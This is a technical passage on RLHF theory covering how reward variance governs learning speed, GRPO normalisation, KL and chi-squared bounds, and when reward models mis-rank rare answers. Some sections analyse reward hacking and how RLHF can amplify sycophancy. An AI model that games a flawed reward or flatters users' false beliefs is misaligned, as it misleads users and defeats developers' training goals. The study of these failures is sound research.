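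The theorem also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while practical algorithms take finite steps and estimate gradients from a few samples per prompt. The constant $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's logits to its weights at any time before the gain occurs. If that sensitivity grew much larger during training, the reward could rise faster than its initial variance suggests. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it does not happen in practice, because reward variance strongly predicted the speed of learning in their experiments. The bound also uses an average over prompts, which a few prompts with widely spread scores can keep high. The theorem then only weakly limits how fast the reward can rise on the other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights.

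### The experiments of 2023

Before this theorem existed, Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for the problem in real training runs. They used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. For each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset, they sampled ten answers and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the reward. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which nearly all answers had the same low reward.

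Most of these tasks were unlike the text the models had learned from. In NarrativeQA the model has to answer a question about a passage, and in ToTTo it has to describe a table in one sentence. The pretrained models often just continued the input text. These continuations all score about equally badly, so the reward hardly varies and the gradient provides little information about what to do instead.

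PPO changed the reward least on prompts whose rewards varied least at the start. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of the later change in that reward was 0.48 under PPO, compared with 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. On ToTTo, the figures were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods, because most prompts with little variation already had a high reward and little left to gain.

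These correlations may also arise because PPO never samples a good answer from the huge space of possible ones. To rule this out, the researchers turned to classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained image and text classifiers to spread their probability over several randomly chosen labels for each example. They then gave one label per example a reward of 1 and all others −1. The rewarded label was among the pretraining labels for only some examples. With exact gradients, reinforcement learning succeeded on those examples but could not reach a high reward on the rest in a reasonable time. Supervised fine-tuning quickly learned both groups.

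The difference comes from how each method treats a label with a small probability $p$. In reinforcement learning, the gradient on that label's logit is proportional to $p$, while in supervised fine-tuning it is proportional to $1-p$, which is near its maximum when $p$ is tiny. For linear models, Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning needs a time of order $1/\mathrm{Var}$ to make the right label the most likely one, while supervised fine-tuning needs only the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. If the right label starts with a probability of one in a million, the variance is about $4\times10^{-6}$, and these expressions come to 250,000 and 6. The general lower bound on training time grows only as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, which is 63 here, so training can be far slower than this bound guarantees.

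On NarrativeQA, they also tried the usual remedies for slow learning. They raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the policy's distribution over tokens, and added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping that distribution spread out.

| Training method | Average reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| PPO, default settings | 0.101 |
| PPO, learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
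| PPO, temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| PPO, entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.537 |

None of the remedies beat the default settings, and most did much worse. A flatter distribution produces more varied text, but random variation in a space this large rarely produces a good answer. Brief supervised fine-tuning worked because it made reasonable answers common enough for PPO to compare them with bad ones. After fine-tuning on only 1% of the labelled prompts for 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning.

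This result is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, several of the rewards were fixed text-similarity measures, and none came from human preferences. Developers today also rarely start RLHF from a model that cannot follow the instruction at all. But the experiments explain part of what the demonstration stage contributes to RLHF, and the same difficulty returns whenever the policy's usual answers to a prompt all get similar scores, either because the prompt is too hard or because the reward model barely distinguishes between them.

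### Does high variance guarantee fast learning?

The results so far show that low variance makes learning slow, which leaves open whether high variance makes it fast. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, offer a guarantee of this kind, which they call the variance-progress theorem. For one sufficiently small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a single prompt, the expected gain in reward is at least

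$$\frac{\eta\,c}{4}\;\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)].$$

The constant $c$ comes from the assumption that $\|\nabla V\|^2\ge c\,\mathrm{Var}$, which already contains most of the link between variance and gradient. Leng and colleagues say that this assumption holds under mild conditions, but $c$ can be very small. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of $N$ answers and gives them equal probability, and half the answers score 1 and half −1. The variance is 1, the largest possible, but each gradient component has size $1/N$, so the squared length of the gradient is only $1/N$. With a million answers, $c$ can be at most one millionth. In a network with shared weights, the gradient is large if some change in the weights would favour many of the good answers at once. If the scores vary only with a feature that the weights cannot influence, the gradient is zero however large the variance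 is.

Networks can often find such shared directions, which may be why variance is a better guide than this worst case suggests. When Leng and colleagues trained a model on problems that combine images and text, choosing prompts partly by reward variance produced larger gradients than choosing them at random.

A run can become slow even with an adequate spread of scores and a good initial policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the initial policy gives the best answers a probability of at least one sixth. Plain policy gradient with exact gradients still needs exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. The probability of the best answers first collapses while the expected reward keeps rising.

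A small example shows how this can begin. The best answer scores 1 and has probability 0.2, a second answer scores 0.9 and has probability 0.6, and the remaining probability is spread over very many answers that score 0. The expected reward is 0.74. By the formula for separate logits, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.052 and the second answer's at 0.096, because the second answer is three times as likely. After normalization, the best answer's probability has fallen slightly. As the second answer becomes more likely, nearly every sample scores 0.9, so the reward variance shrinks and the expected reward plateaus.

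A fixed KL penalty does not prevent the collapse in the case that Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy reach a high reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back noticeably only after the best answers have become exponentially rare. They propose replacing the reference policy with the current one from time to time, which allows a stronger penalty at each stage. The theorem concerns one constructed case, so it doesn't show how often real runs stall in this way. It does show that measuring reward variance at the start can miss a slowdown that develops later.

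### Larger rewards, larger steps and Adam

Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the gradient of the expected reward ten times larger. If $\beta$ also grows tenfold, the effect is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 10. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the KL penalty also becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant repairs a reward model whose scores are correct but uniformly compressed. More often, though, the variance is low because almost all of the policy's answers really do score alike. Suppose a good answer scores 1 and has a probability of one in a million, while every other answer scores 0. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 raises the standard deviation from 0.001 to 1. With 64 samples per batch, the good answer still appears in only about one batch in 15,600, and the other batches still produce no update. When the good answer does appear,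 the update is 1,000 times larger and may do damage.

Scaling the rewards also amplifies errors in the scores, and it does not change their relative spread across prompts. If the standard deviation is 1 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, the first remains 100 times the second after scaling, so a step size that suits the second prompt will be far too large for the first. Razin and colleagues tried scaling the rewards in preliminary experiments for their 2025 paper, and it did not change the pattern of their results. They suggest it might help in combination with better gradient estimates, for example from more samples per prompt.

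Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the whole gradient shrinks tenfold, Adam's updates stay nearly the same, so the lower bound for gradient flow does not directly apply to Adam. Scaling up the rewards therefore has little effect under Adam beyond weakening the KL penalty.

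Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the batch gradient after the contributions of different prompts are added together. A prompt with little reward variance therefore contributes the same small share as before. If all the prompts have little variance, Adam restores the size of the steps, but their direction may come mostly from sampling noise. Razin, Zhou and colleagues used Adam in the benchmark runs and the controlled classification runs of 2023, and found slow learning in both.

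### What GRPO's normalisation changes

By dividing by the group's standard deviation, GRPO rescales the rewards separately for each prompt, which Adam cannot do. Suppose one answer in a group of $G$ scores 1 and the others score 0. The mean is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the successful answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}.$$

For $G=64$ this is about 7.9, while each of the other answers gets −0.13. No answer in a group of that size can have a larger advantage, as *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the variance, which changes the result only slightly.)

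If the best answer scores only 0.001 more than the others, its advantage is still 7.9. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes this point about rewards that move in small steps. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be just under 0.001, so GRPO magnifies the difference about 8,000 times. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

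When rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ gives hard prompts more relative weight but does not weight all prompts equally. Let $\Delta s$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the successful answers minus its average over the failures. Without the division, the group's average update is $\sigma^2\Delta s$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division changes this to $\sigma\,\Delta s$. In a group of 64 answers without the division, the factor multiplying $\Delta s$ is about 16 times larger with 32 successes than with one. With the division, it is about four times larger.

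If all the answers in the group succeed or all fail, there is nothing to rescale. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. At a success rate of 1%, it happens in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. When successes are much rarer than one per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the average update about $\sqrt G$ times larger, or eight times for $G=64$, but the update remains proportional to $p$.

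On a hard prompt, the groups that do contain a success also make the success rate look too high. In a group of eight, one success gives an observed success rate of 12.5%, even if the true rate is 1%. The baseline is then too high, and the successful answer gets too little credit. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

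Learned reward models give continuous scores, so exact ties are rare and GRPO nearly always magnifies some difference between answers. Suppose the quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Only a tenth of the variance in the scores then reflects quality. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, it still gives this prompt advantages as large as those on a prompt where the answers differ clearly. RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which skip this division, would give it advantages about a third as large as on a prompt where quality has a standard deviation of 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate, which is inversely proportional to the reward variance when other factors stay equal.

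Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) support this analysis. Removing the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. Whether to normalise therefore depends on how far developers can trust small differences in score.

Random errors tend to cancel over many updates, but a reward model's errors are often systematic. For example, the policy's explanations of the sky may have become about equally good, while the reward model scores those with bullet points 0.01 higher. This preference has a weak effect under RLOO. Under GRPO, if the scores differ in no other way, it produces full-sized advantages in every group that contains both formats, until almost every answer has bullet points.

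## What low reward variance under one policy implies about rewards elsewhere

A reward model that gives nearly the same score to all the answers one policy writes may still give very different scores to another policy's answers. Variance weights each score by how often the policy produces the answer, so it contains almost no information about answers the policy hardly ever writes. A moderate change in the policy can make those answers common, so training against the reward model could still do much good or much harm.

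Suppose the initial policy uses six everyday comparisons to explain why the sky is blue once in a million samples. For simplicity, we treat all such answers as a single output. The reward model scores this output 1 and every other output 0. The expected reward is then $10^{-6}$, the reward variance is almost $10^{-6}$, and the standard deviation is about 0.001.

### What the variance bounds

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often unusual rewards occur. If $V$ is the expected reward under the initial policy, then

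$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(|r(y)-V|\ge c\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{c^2}.$$

In the example, at most four samples in a million can score 0.5 or more away from the mean, but the inequality does not limit how extreme those rare scores are. An output with probability $p$ contributes $p\,(r(y)-V)^2$ to the variance, so its score can differ from the mean by up to $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/p}$. With a variance of $10^{-6}$, an output with a probability of 1% can deviate by up to 0.01, and an output with a probability of one in a million can deviate by up to 1. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the variance places no further limit on the score of an output whose probability is below a quarter of the variance.

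Nearly every individual text is so rare that its score has almost no effect on the variance. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Low variance therefore constrains the scores of common kinds of answer as groups, but it constrains the scores of hardly any individual answers.

Razin and colleagues rely in one of their proofs on the fact that a reward model can give nearly the same reward to every output that has a non-negligible probability and still rank all outputs in any order, right or wrong.

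### A bound that uses chi-squared divergence

To say anything about another policy $\pi$, one has to limit how far it is from the initial one. The chi-squared divergence is the variance, under the initial policy, of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

A short calculation connects it to the reward. The ratio minus one averages to zero under the initial policy, so subtracting $V$ from the reward changes nothing, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

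$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)(r-V)\right]\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

So if reward variance is low under one policy, it is also low under every policy close to it in chi-squared divergence. The same argument works for the true reward if the bound uses the true reward's variance.

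A policy that writes six comparisons half the time and otherwise behaves as before has an expected reward of 0.5. The six-comparison answer is now 500,000 times as likely, so the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. The bound is then $0.001\times 500=0.5$, which exactly equals the gain in expected reward.

The two sides agree whenever the change in relative probability is proportional to $r-V$. This holds for success conditioning, a common training method in which developers sample outputs, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the relative improvement, the chi-squared divergence and the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean are all equal. As an example of the method failing, the paper gives a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time.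 Imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

The success rates of those two actions have a variance of $2.5\times10^{-5}$, 25 times the variance in the six-comparison example. Yet one round of exact success conditioning would raise the expected reward in the six-comparison example from one in a million to 1, because every success has six comparisons. (Finding the first success would take about a million samples.) So the variance alone does not predict how large the gain can be, even for one fixed method.

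### The same policy is close in KL

RLHF usually penalises KL divergence, and by that measure the policy that earns 0.5 is not far away. If $p$ is the initial probability of the high-scoring answer and $q$ the new one, the KL divergence is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which comes to 6.2 nats for $p=10^{-6}$ and $q=0.5$. Best-of-N sampling with $N$ around 1,300 has about the same limit on its divergence, and nobody would regard that as a radical change to a model.

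More generally, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a gain of $g$ can cost as little as about $g\log(g/\mathrm{Var})$ nats. The variance enters only through a logarithm. Another short calculation shows that the cost cannot be much lower than this. It starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

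Put $f=t(r-V)$ and use Bennett's classical bound on the last term, $\mathrm{Var}\cdot(e^t-1-t)$. Choosing the best $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;(g+\mathrm{Var})\log\Big(1+\frac{g}{\mathrm{Var}}\Big)-g.$$

For a gain of 0.5 and a variance of $10^{-6}$, the minimum KL divergence is 6.1 nats, so the example is nearly the worst case. Reducing the variance to $10^{-12}$ raises this minimum only to 13.0 nats, while the chi-squared divergence needed for the same gain rises from 250,000 to 250 billion.

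The two measures differ so much because chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence as a rare output becomes common. Russo shows that an output with initial probability $\delta$ can rise to a probability of order $\sqrt\delta$ under a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence, and of order $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a fixed limit on KL. With $\delta=10^{-6}$ and a limit of 1 on each divergence, the maximum probabilities are 0.1% and 9.5%. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends penalising chi-squared divergence for this reason, and reports that it often prevented reward hacking better than KL did.

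### When variance does limit the gain under KL

When updates are small, the standard deviation controls the gain for any reward. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that an update with a small KL budget $\delta$ gains $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times a factor built from variances and covariances, plus terms of order $\delta$. When the update follows the reward itself, that factor is the reward's standard deviation. In the six-comparison example, the approximation fails once the budget is no longer small compared with $10^{-6}$ nats. At 6.2 nats it predicts a gain of 0.0035, about 140 times too low.

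If rewards have a Gaussian distribution under the initial policy, the formula holds at any distance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) put a Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ into the entropy inequality, which gives a gain of at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for a KL budget $K$. The best choice of $t$ turns this into

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

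With $\sigma=0.001$, a gain of 0.5 would need 125,000 nats. The six-comparison reward has the same variance and needs 6.2.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) ties limits on the gain to how quickly high rewards become rare under the initial policy. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* if some number $\tau^2$, called a proxy variance, satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{t(r-V)}]\le e^{t^2\tau^2/2}$ for all $t$. The gain is then at most $\tau\sqrt{2K}$. Every bounded reward has a finite proxy variance, but the smallest one can be far larger than the ordinary variance. According to *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019), the smallest proxy variance is never below the ordinary variance, and for most standard bounded distributions the two are equal exactly when the distribution is symmetric.

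The six-comparison reward is about as asymmetric as a reward can be. Since 1998, statisticians have known the smallest proxy variance for a variable that takes the values 0 and 1, and *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) derives it again. For a success probability of one in a million, it is 0.036, or 36,000 times the variance. The resulting limit on the gain at 6.2 nats is 0.67, well above the actual gain of 0.5. Heavy-tailed rewards have no finite proxy variance.

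Some evidence suggests that learned rewards often behave more like the Gaussian case. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A scaling law derived for Gaussian rewards, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. However, they sampled 600 responses per prompt, and a sample that size will usually miss responses rarer than one in a few thousand. A good fit within the sampled range doesn't show how the reward model would score an answer like the one in the example.

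### Close in KL, far in training time

Policy gradient would take very long to find the policy that is 6.2 nats away. Give each output its own logit, use exact gradients without a KL penalty, and let the initial policy spread the remaining probability thinly over many other answers. The logit of the six-comparison answer then rises at a rate of $q(1-q)$, and its probability responds to the logit at a further rate of $q(1-q)$, so

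$$\frac{dq}{dt}=q^2(1-q)^2.$$

If $q$ starts at $10^{-6}$, it takes almost exactly $1/10^{-6}$, or a million, units of time to reach one half. This agrees with an upper bound by Razin and colleagues, who show that if the reward model scores one output sufficiently above all others, training time is at most on the order of one over that output's initial probability.

The answer's probability grows very unevenly. Its first doubling, from one in a million to two in a million, takes half the total time. It reaches 1% after about 999,900 units and needs only 108 more to reach 50%. A plot of the average reward would look flat for 99.99% of the run and then jump.

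A smaller experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) also shows how poorly KL divergence predicts training time. The policy chooses among three actions. When the best action started with a probability of 5%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When it started at 1%, with the other 4 percentage points moved to a worse action, the policy first shifted towards that worse action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The KL divergence of the policy that always takes the best action from the starting policy was 3.0 nats in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

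The estimate of a million units assumes that each output has its own logit. In a language model all outputs share weights, so training on other prompts can make the six-comparison answer more common even if this prompt contributes no gradient. A 200-token answer becomes 500,000 times as likely if each of its tokens becomes about 7% more likely on average. If everyday comparisons earn clearly higher scores on a thousand other prompts, the policy may learn the habit there and apply it to the sky prompt. Low reward variance on the sky prompt would then not keep the six-comparison answer rare.

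### How the slope changes along the way

The tilted policy shows where training would lead if time were no obstacle. Let $s=1/\beta$, so that a larger $s$ means a weaker KL penalty, and write $\pi_s\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{sr}$. Since $\log\pi_s=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+sr-\log Z(s)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(s)$ is the expected reward under $\pi_s$, each log-probability changes at the rate $r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r]$. Multiplying by any bounded quantity $f(y)$ and averaging gives

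$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(f,r).$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity in order to study when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Taking $f$ to be the proxy reward $r$, and then the true reward $r^*$, gives the two cases that matter here:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}[r],\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(r^*,r).$$

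The proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the *current* reward variance. The variance under the initial policy is only the slope at $s=0$. To know the total gain, one would have to add up the variances of all the policies on the way. For a Gaussian reward the variance stays constant as $s$ grows, so the first slope determines everything. In the six-comparison example it changes enormously:

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Expected proxy reward | Reward variance | KL from the initial policy (nats) |
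|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| 0.072 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 13.8 |

The last row also has low variance, this time because nearly every answer has six comparisons. Two policies can therefore have similarly low variance even when one scores near the bottom of the reward scale and the other near the top.

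A strong enough penalty does make low initial variance informative. The variance itself changes at a rate equal to the third central moment, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r])^3]$. If all rewards lie within a range of width $R$, this moment is at most $R$ times the variance, so the variance can grow no faster than $e^{Rs}$. Integrating gives a limit on the gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;\frac{e^{R/\beta}-1}{R}.$$

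With $R=1$ and a variance of $10^{-6}$, the tilted policy can gain at most $6\times10^{-6}$ for $\beta=0.5$ and at most 0.022 for $\beta=0.1$. Below about $\beta=0.07$, the limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves two exact expressions for the tilted policy's total gain in proxy reward. The gain equals $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the initial and tilted policies, one in each direction. It also equals the covariance, under the initial policy, between the reward and the normalised weight $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Developers can therefore estimate the gain for any $\beta$ by scoring samples from the initial policy, before any training.

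In their experiments, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for small $\beta$. But an estimate can settle on the wrong value. In the six-comparison example, 1,000 samples have a 99.9% chance of containing no high-scoring answer, and the estimated gain is then exactly zero for every $\beta$. Even after 10,000 samples without an unusual score, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of unusual answers is 0.03%. If unusual answers are that common and score 1, a policy only 3.4 nats away gains 0.5.

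### The true reward can change direction

The covariance identity also applies to the true reward. A covariance is never larger in magnitude than the product of the two standard deviations, so low variance in the proxy reward limits how fast the true reward can initially rise or fall. Suppose people value the six-comparison answers at 0 and all others at 0.8. The true reward then initially falls by less than one millionth per unit of $s$. At $\beta=0.072$, it has dropped to 0.4 and is falling by 0.2 per unit of $s$.

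The covariance can also change sign. Shapira and colleagues describe a reward model that is right about typical answers and wrong about a few. For illustration, suppose half of the initial policy's answers are good and score 1. The bad half score 0, except for one bad answer in a thousand, which scores 5. Good answers score higher on average, so a mild tilt helps. At $\beta=0.9$, 71% of the answers are good. At $\beta=0.5$, the rare high-scoring bad answers make up most of the answers, and only 24% are good. At $\beta=0.3$, only 0.2% are good.

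Shapira and colleagues also suggest that RLHF will hardly amplify agreement with false beliefs if the initial policy almost always gives the same kind of answer regardless of what the user believes, because the change in the share of agreeing answers contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial share. This is correct for weak optimisation. But their formula multiplies that factor by the gap in average $e^{r/\beta}$ between the two kinds of answer, which can be large enough to offset a small $p(1-p)$. With the numbers from the six-comparison example, $p(1-p)$ is one millionth and the share still rises by a half at $\beta=0.072$.

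### Directions in which the initial policy already varies

Low variance carries over much better when the scores on familiar and unfamiliar answers depend on the same features in the same way. In the linear model, $r=w\cdot\phi$, the reward variance under any policy is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]=w^\top\Sigma_\pi\,w,$$

where $\Sigma_\pi$ is the covariance matrix of the features over that policy's answers. Its entries record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is the matrix for the initial policy, then

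$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]\le\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\ \text{ for every choice of weights}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \kappa\,\Sigma_{\text{ref}}-\Sigma_\pi\ \text{ is positive semidefinite}.$$

The condition means that the new policy's variance is at most $\kappa$ times the initial policy's in every direction of feature space. If the new policy varies in a direction where the initial policy did not, no finite $\kappa$ satisfies the condition.

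The expected reward depends on how far the average features move. Let $m$ be the change in the average features between the two policies. Cauchy-Schwarz, applied with the matrix $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$ (assumed invertible), gives

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big|=|w\cdot m|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}\;\sqrt{m^\top\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\,m}.$$

The last factor measures the shift in units of the initial policy's own spread. It is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and often much smaller, because an answer can be entirely new and still have ordinary features.

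Suppose the features are the number of correct steps and the number of everyday comparisons. Under the initial policy, the number of steps has a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a hundred has two comparisons and the rest have one, so that feature has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Under the new policy, the steps are unchanged, but half the answers have six comparisons and half have one. Consider two reward models:

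| | Model P: 0.1 per correct step | Model Q: 1 per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, initial policy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward variance, new policy | 0.01 | 6.25 |
| Change in expected reward | 0 | +2.5 |

Both models' rewards vary equally little across the initial policy's answers, P's because it gives little weight to correct steps, which vary a lot, and Q's because it gives a large weight to comparisons, which hardly vary. Since the two features are uncorrelated here, a model with a reward variance of 0.01 can give each correct step a weight of at most 0.1, so a new policy that wrote one more correct step on average would gain at most 0.1 from it. But a change of 2.5 comparisons is 25 of the initial policy's standard deviations, so it could change the reward by as much as 2.5 under the same variance.

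The same matrix also determines what can be learned from preference data. If labellers compare pairs of independent samples from the initial policy, the average outer product of the feature differences is exactly $2\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$. The comparisons therefore provide the least information about the weights in the same directions where low reward variance constrains them least.

The variance formula holds exactly for a reward model with a scoring layer if $\phi$ is the last internal state. However, checking the condition on $\kappa$ requires samples from the new policy, and these internal states have thousands of dimensions. The six-comparison reward also fits the formula if the network has a feature that responds only to such answers. That feature's variance rises from $10^{-6}$ to 0.25, so $\kappa$ is at least 250,000.

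### Flat everywhere or flat only nearby

Two different reward models can both produce a reward variance of $10^{-6}$ under the initial policy. One gives all possible outputs rewards within a band 0.002 wide, so no policy can gain more than 0.002 in expected reward. The tilted policy then makes no output more than $e^{0.002/\beta}$ times as likely as before, an increase of about 2% for $\beta=0.1$. The other gives the same reward to almost everything the initial policy writes, but a reward higher by 1 to some very rare answers. With the same $\beta$, each of those answers becomes about 21,600 times as likely.

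Scores on the initial policy's usual answers can't show whether the reward model scores other answers much higher. To check for this, developers have to score answers that were written by other language models, deliberately altered, or found by searching for high scores. Even if none of these score much higher, there may be others that do.

A reward model that is nearly flat across all outputs is safe only if its range of rewards is small relative to the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Dividing all rewards and $\beta$ by 1,000 leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so rewards that span only 0.002 still allow large changes in behaviour when $\beta$ is 0.0001. Those changes could substantially lower the true reward, even though the proxy reward can hardly move. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so if a reward model ranks answers in the wrong order, best-of-N picks the wrong answers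 just as reliably when the scores are close together as when they are far apart.

Low reward variance delays harm under plain policy gradient, because the lower bound on training time applies to decreases in the true reward as well as increases. This can offer protection in a short run. With separate logits, for example, a run of 10,000 time units would leave the probability of the six-comparison answer at about 1.01 in a million. But the delay depends on the starting policy and the training method, and both can change while the reward model stays the same. If new demonstrations raise the initial share of six-comparison answers to 1%, the delay falls from a million time units to 108.

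## Why the best reward model depends on the policy being trained

The more accurate of two reward models, which a developer would normally choose, can train a policy more slowly, because accuracy doesn't measure the spacing of the scores, which affects the speed of learning. In their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make learning arbitrarily slow. They also prove that, for the same reason, which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy.

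### A perfect ranking with slow learning

The first theorem concerns one prompt and a policy with a separate logit for each answer. The goal is to raise the expected true reward by $\delta$ from its initial value $V_0$. Let $y^+$ be an answer whose true reward exceeds $V_0+\delta$. For any number $T\ge1$, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models.

The perfectly accurate one gives every answer a score between 0 and $1/T$, in the correct order. No two scores differ by more than $1/T$, so the reward variance is at most $1/T^2$. With $n$ training prompts, the lower bound on training time for separate logits then gives

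$$t_\delta\;\ge\;2n\,\big(1-e^{-\delta/2}\big)\,T.$$

The inaccurate one gives $y^+$ a score of 1 and all other answers scores between 0 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)$, in reverse order. It ranks a pair correctly only if the pair contains $y^+$, so its accuracy over all pairs is at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers. Yet learning is fast. The score of $y^+$ alone lifts the expected proxy reward to at least $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)$, so every other answer starts with a negative advantage and probability flows to $y^+$. If the KL penalty is weak enough,

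$$t_\delta\;\le\;\frac{4n}{(1-\rho)^4}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\frac1\rho\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{V_0+\delta+1}{r^*(y^+)+1}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of $y^+$ that guarantees the goal even if all other answers have the lowest possible true reward, −1.

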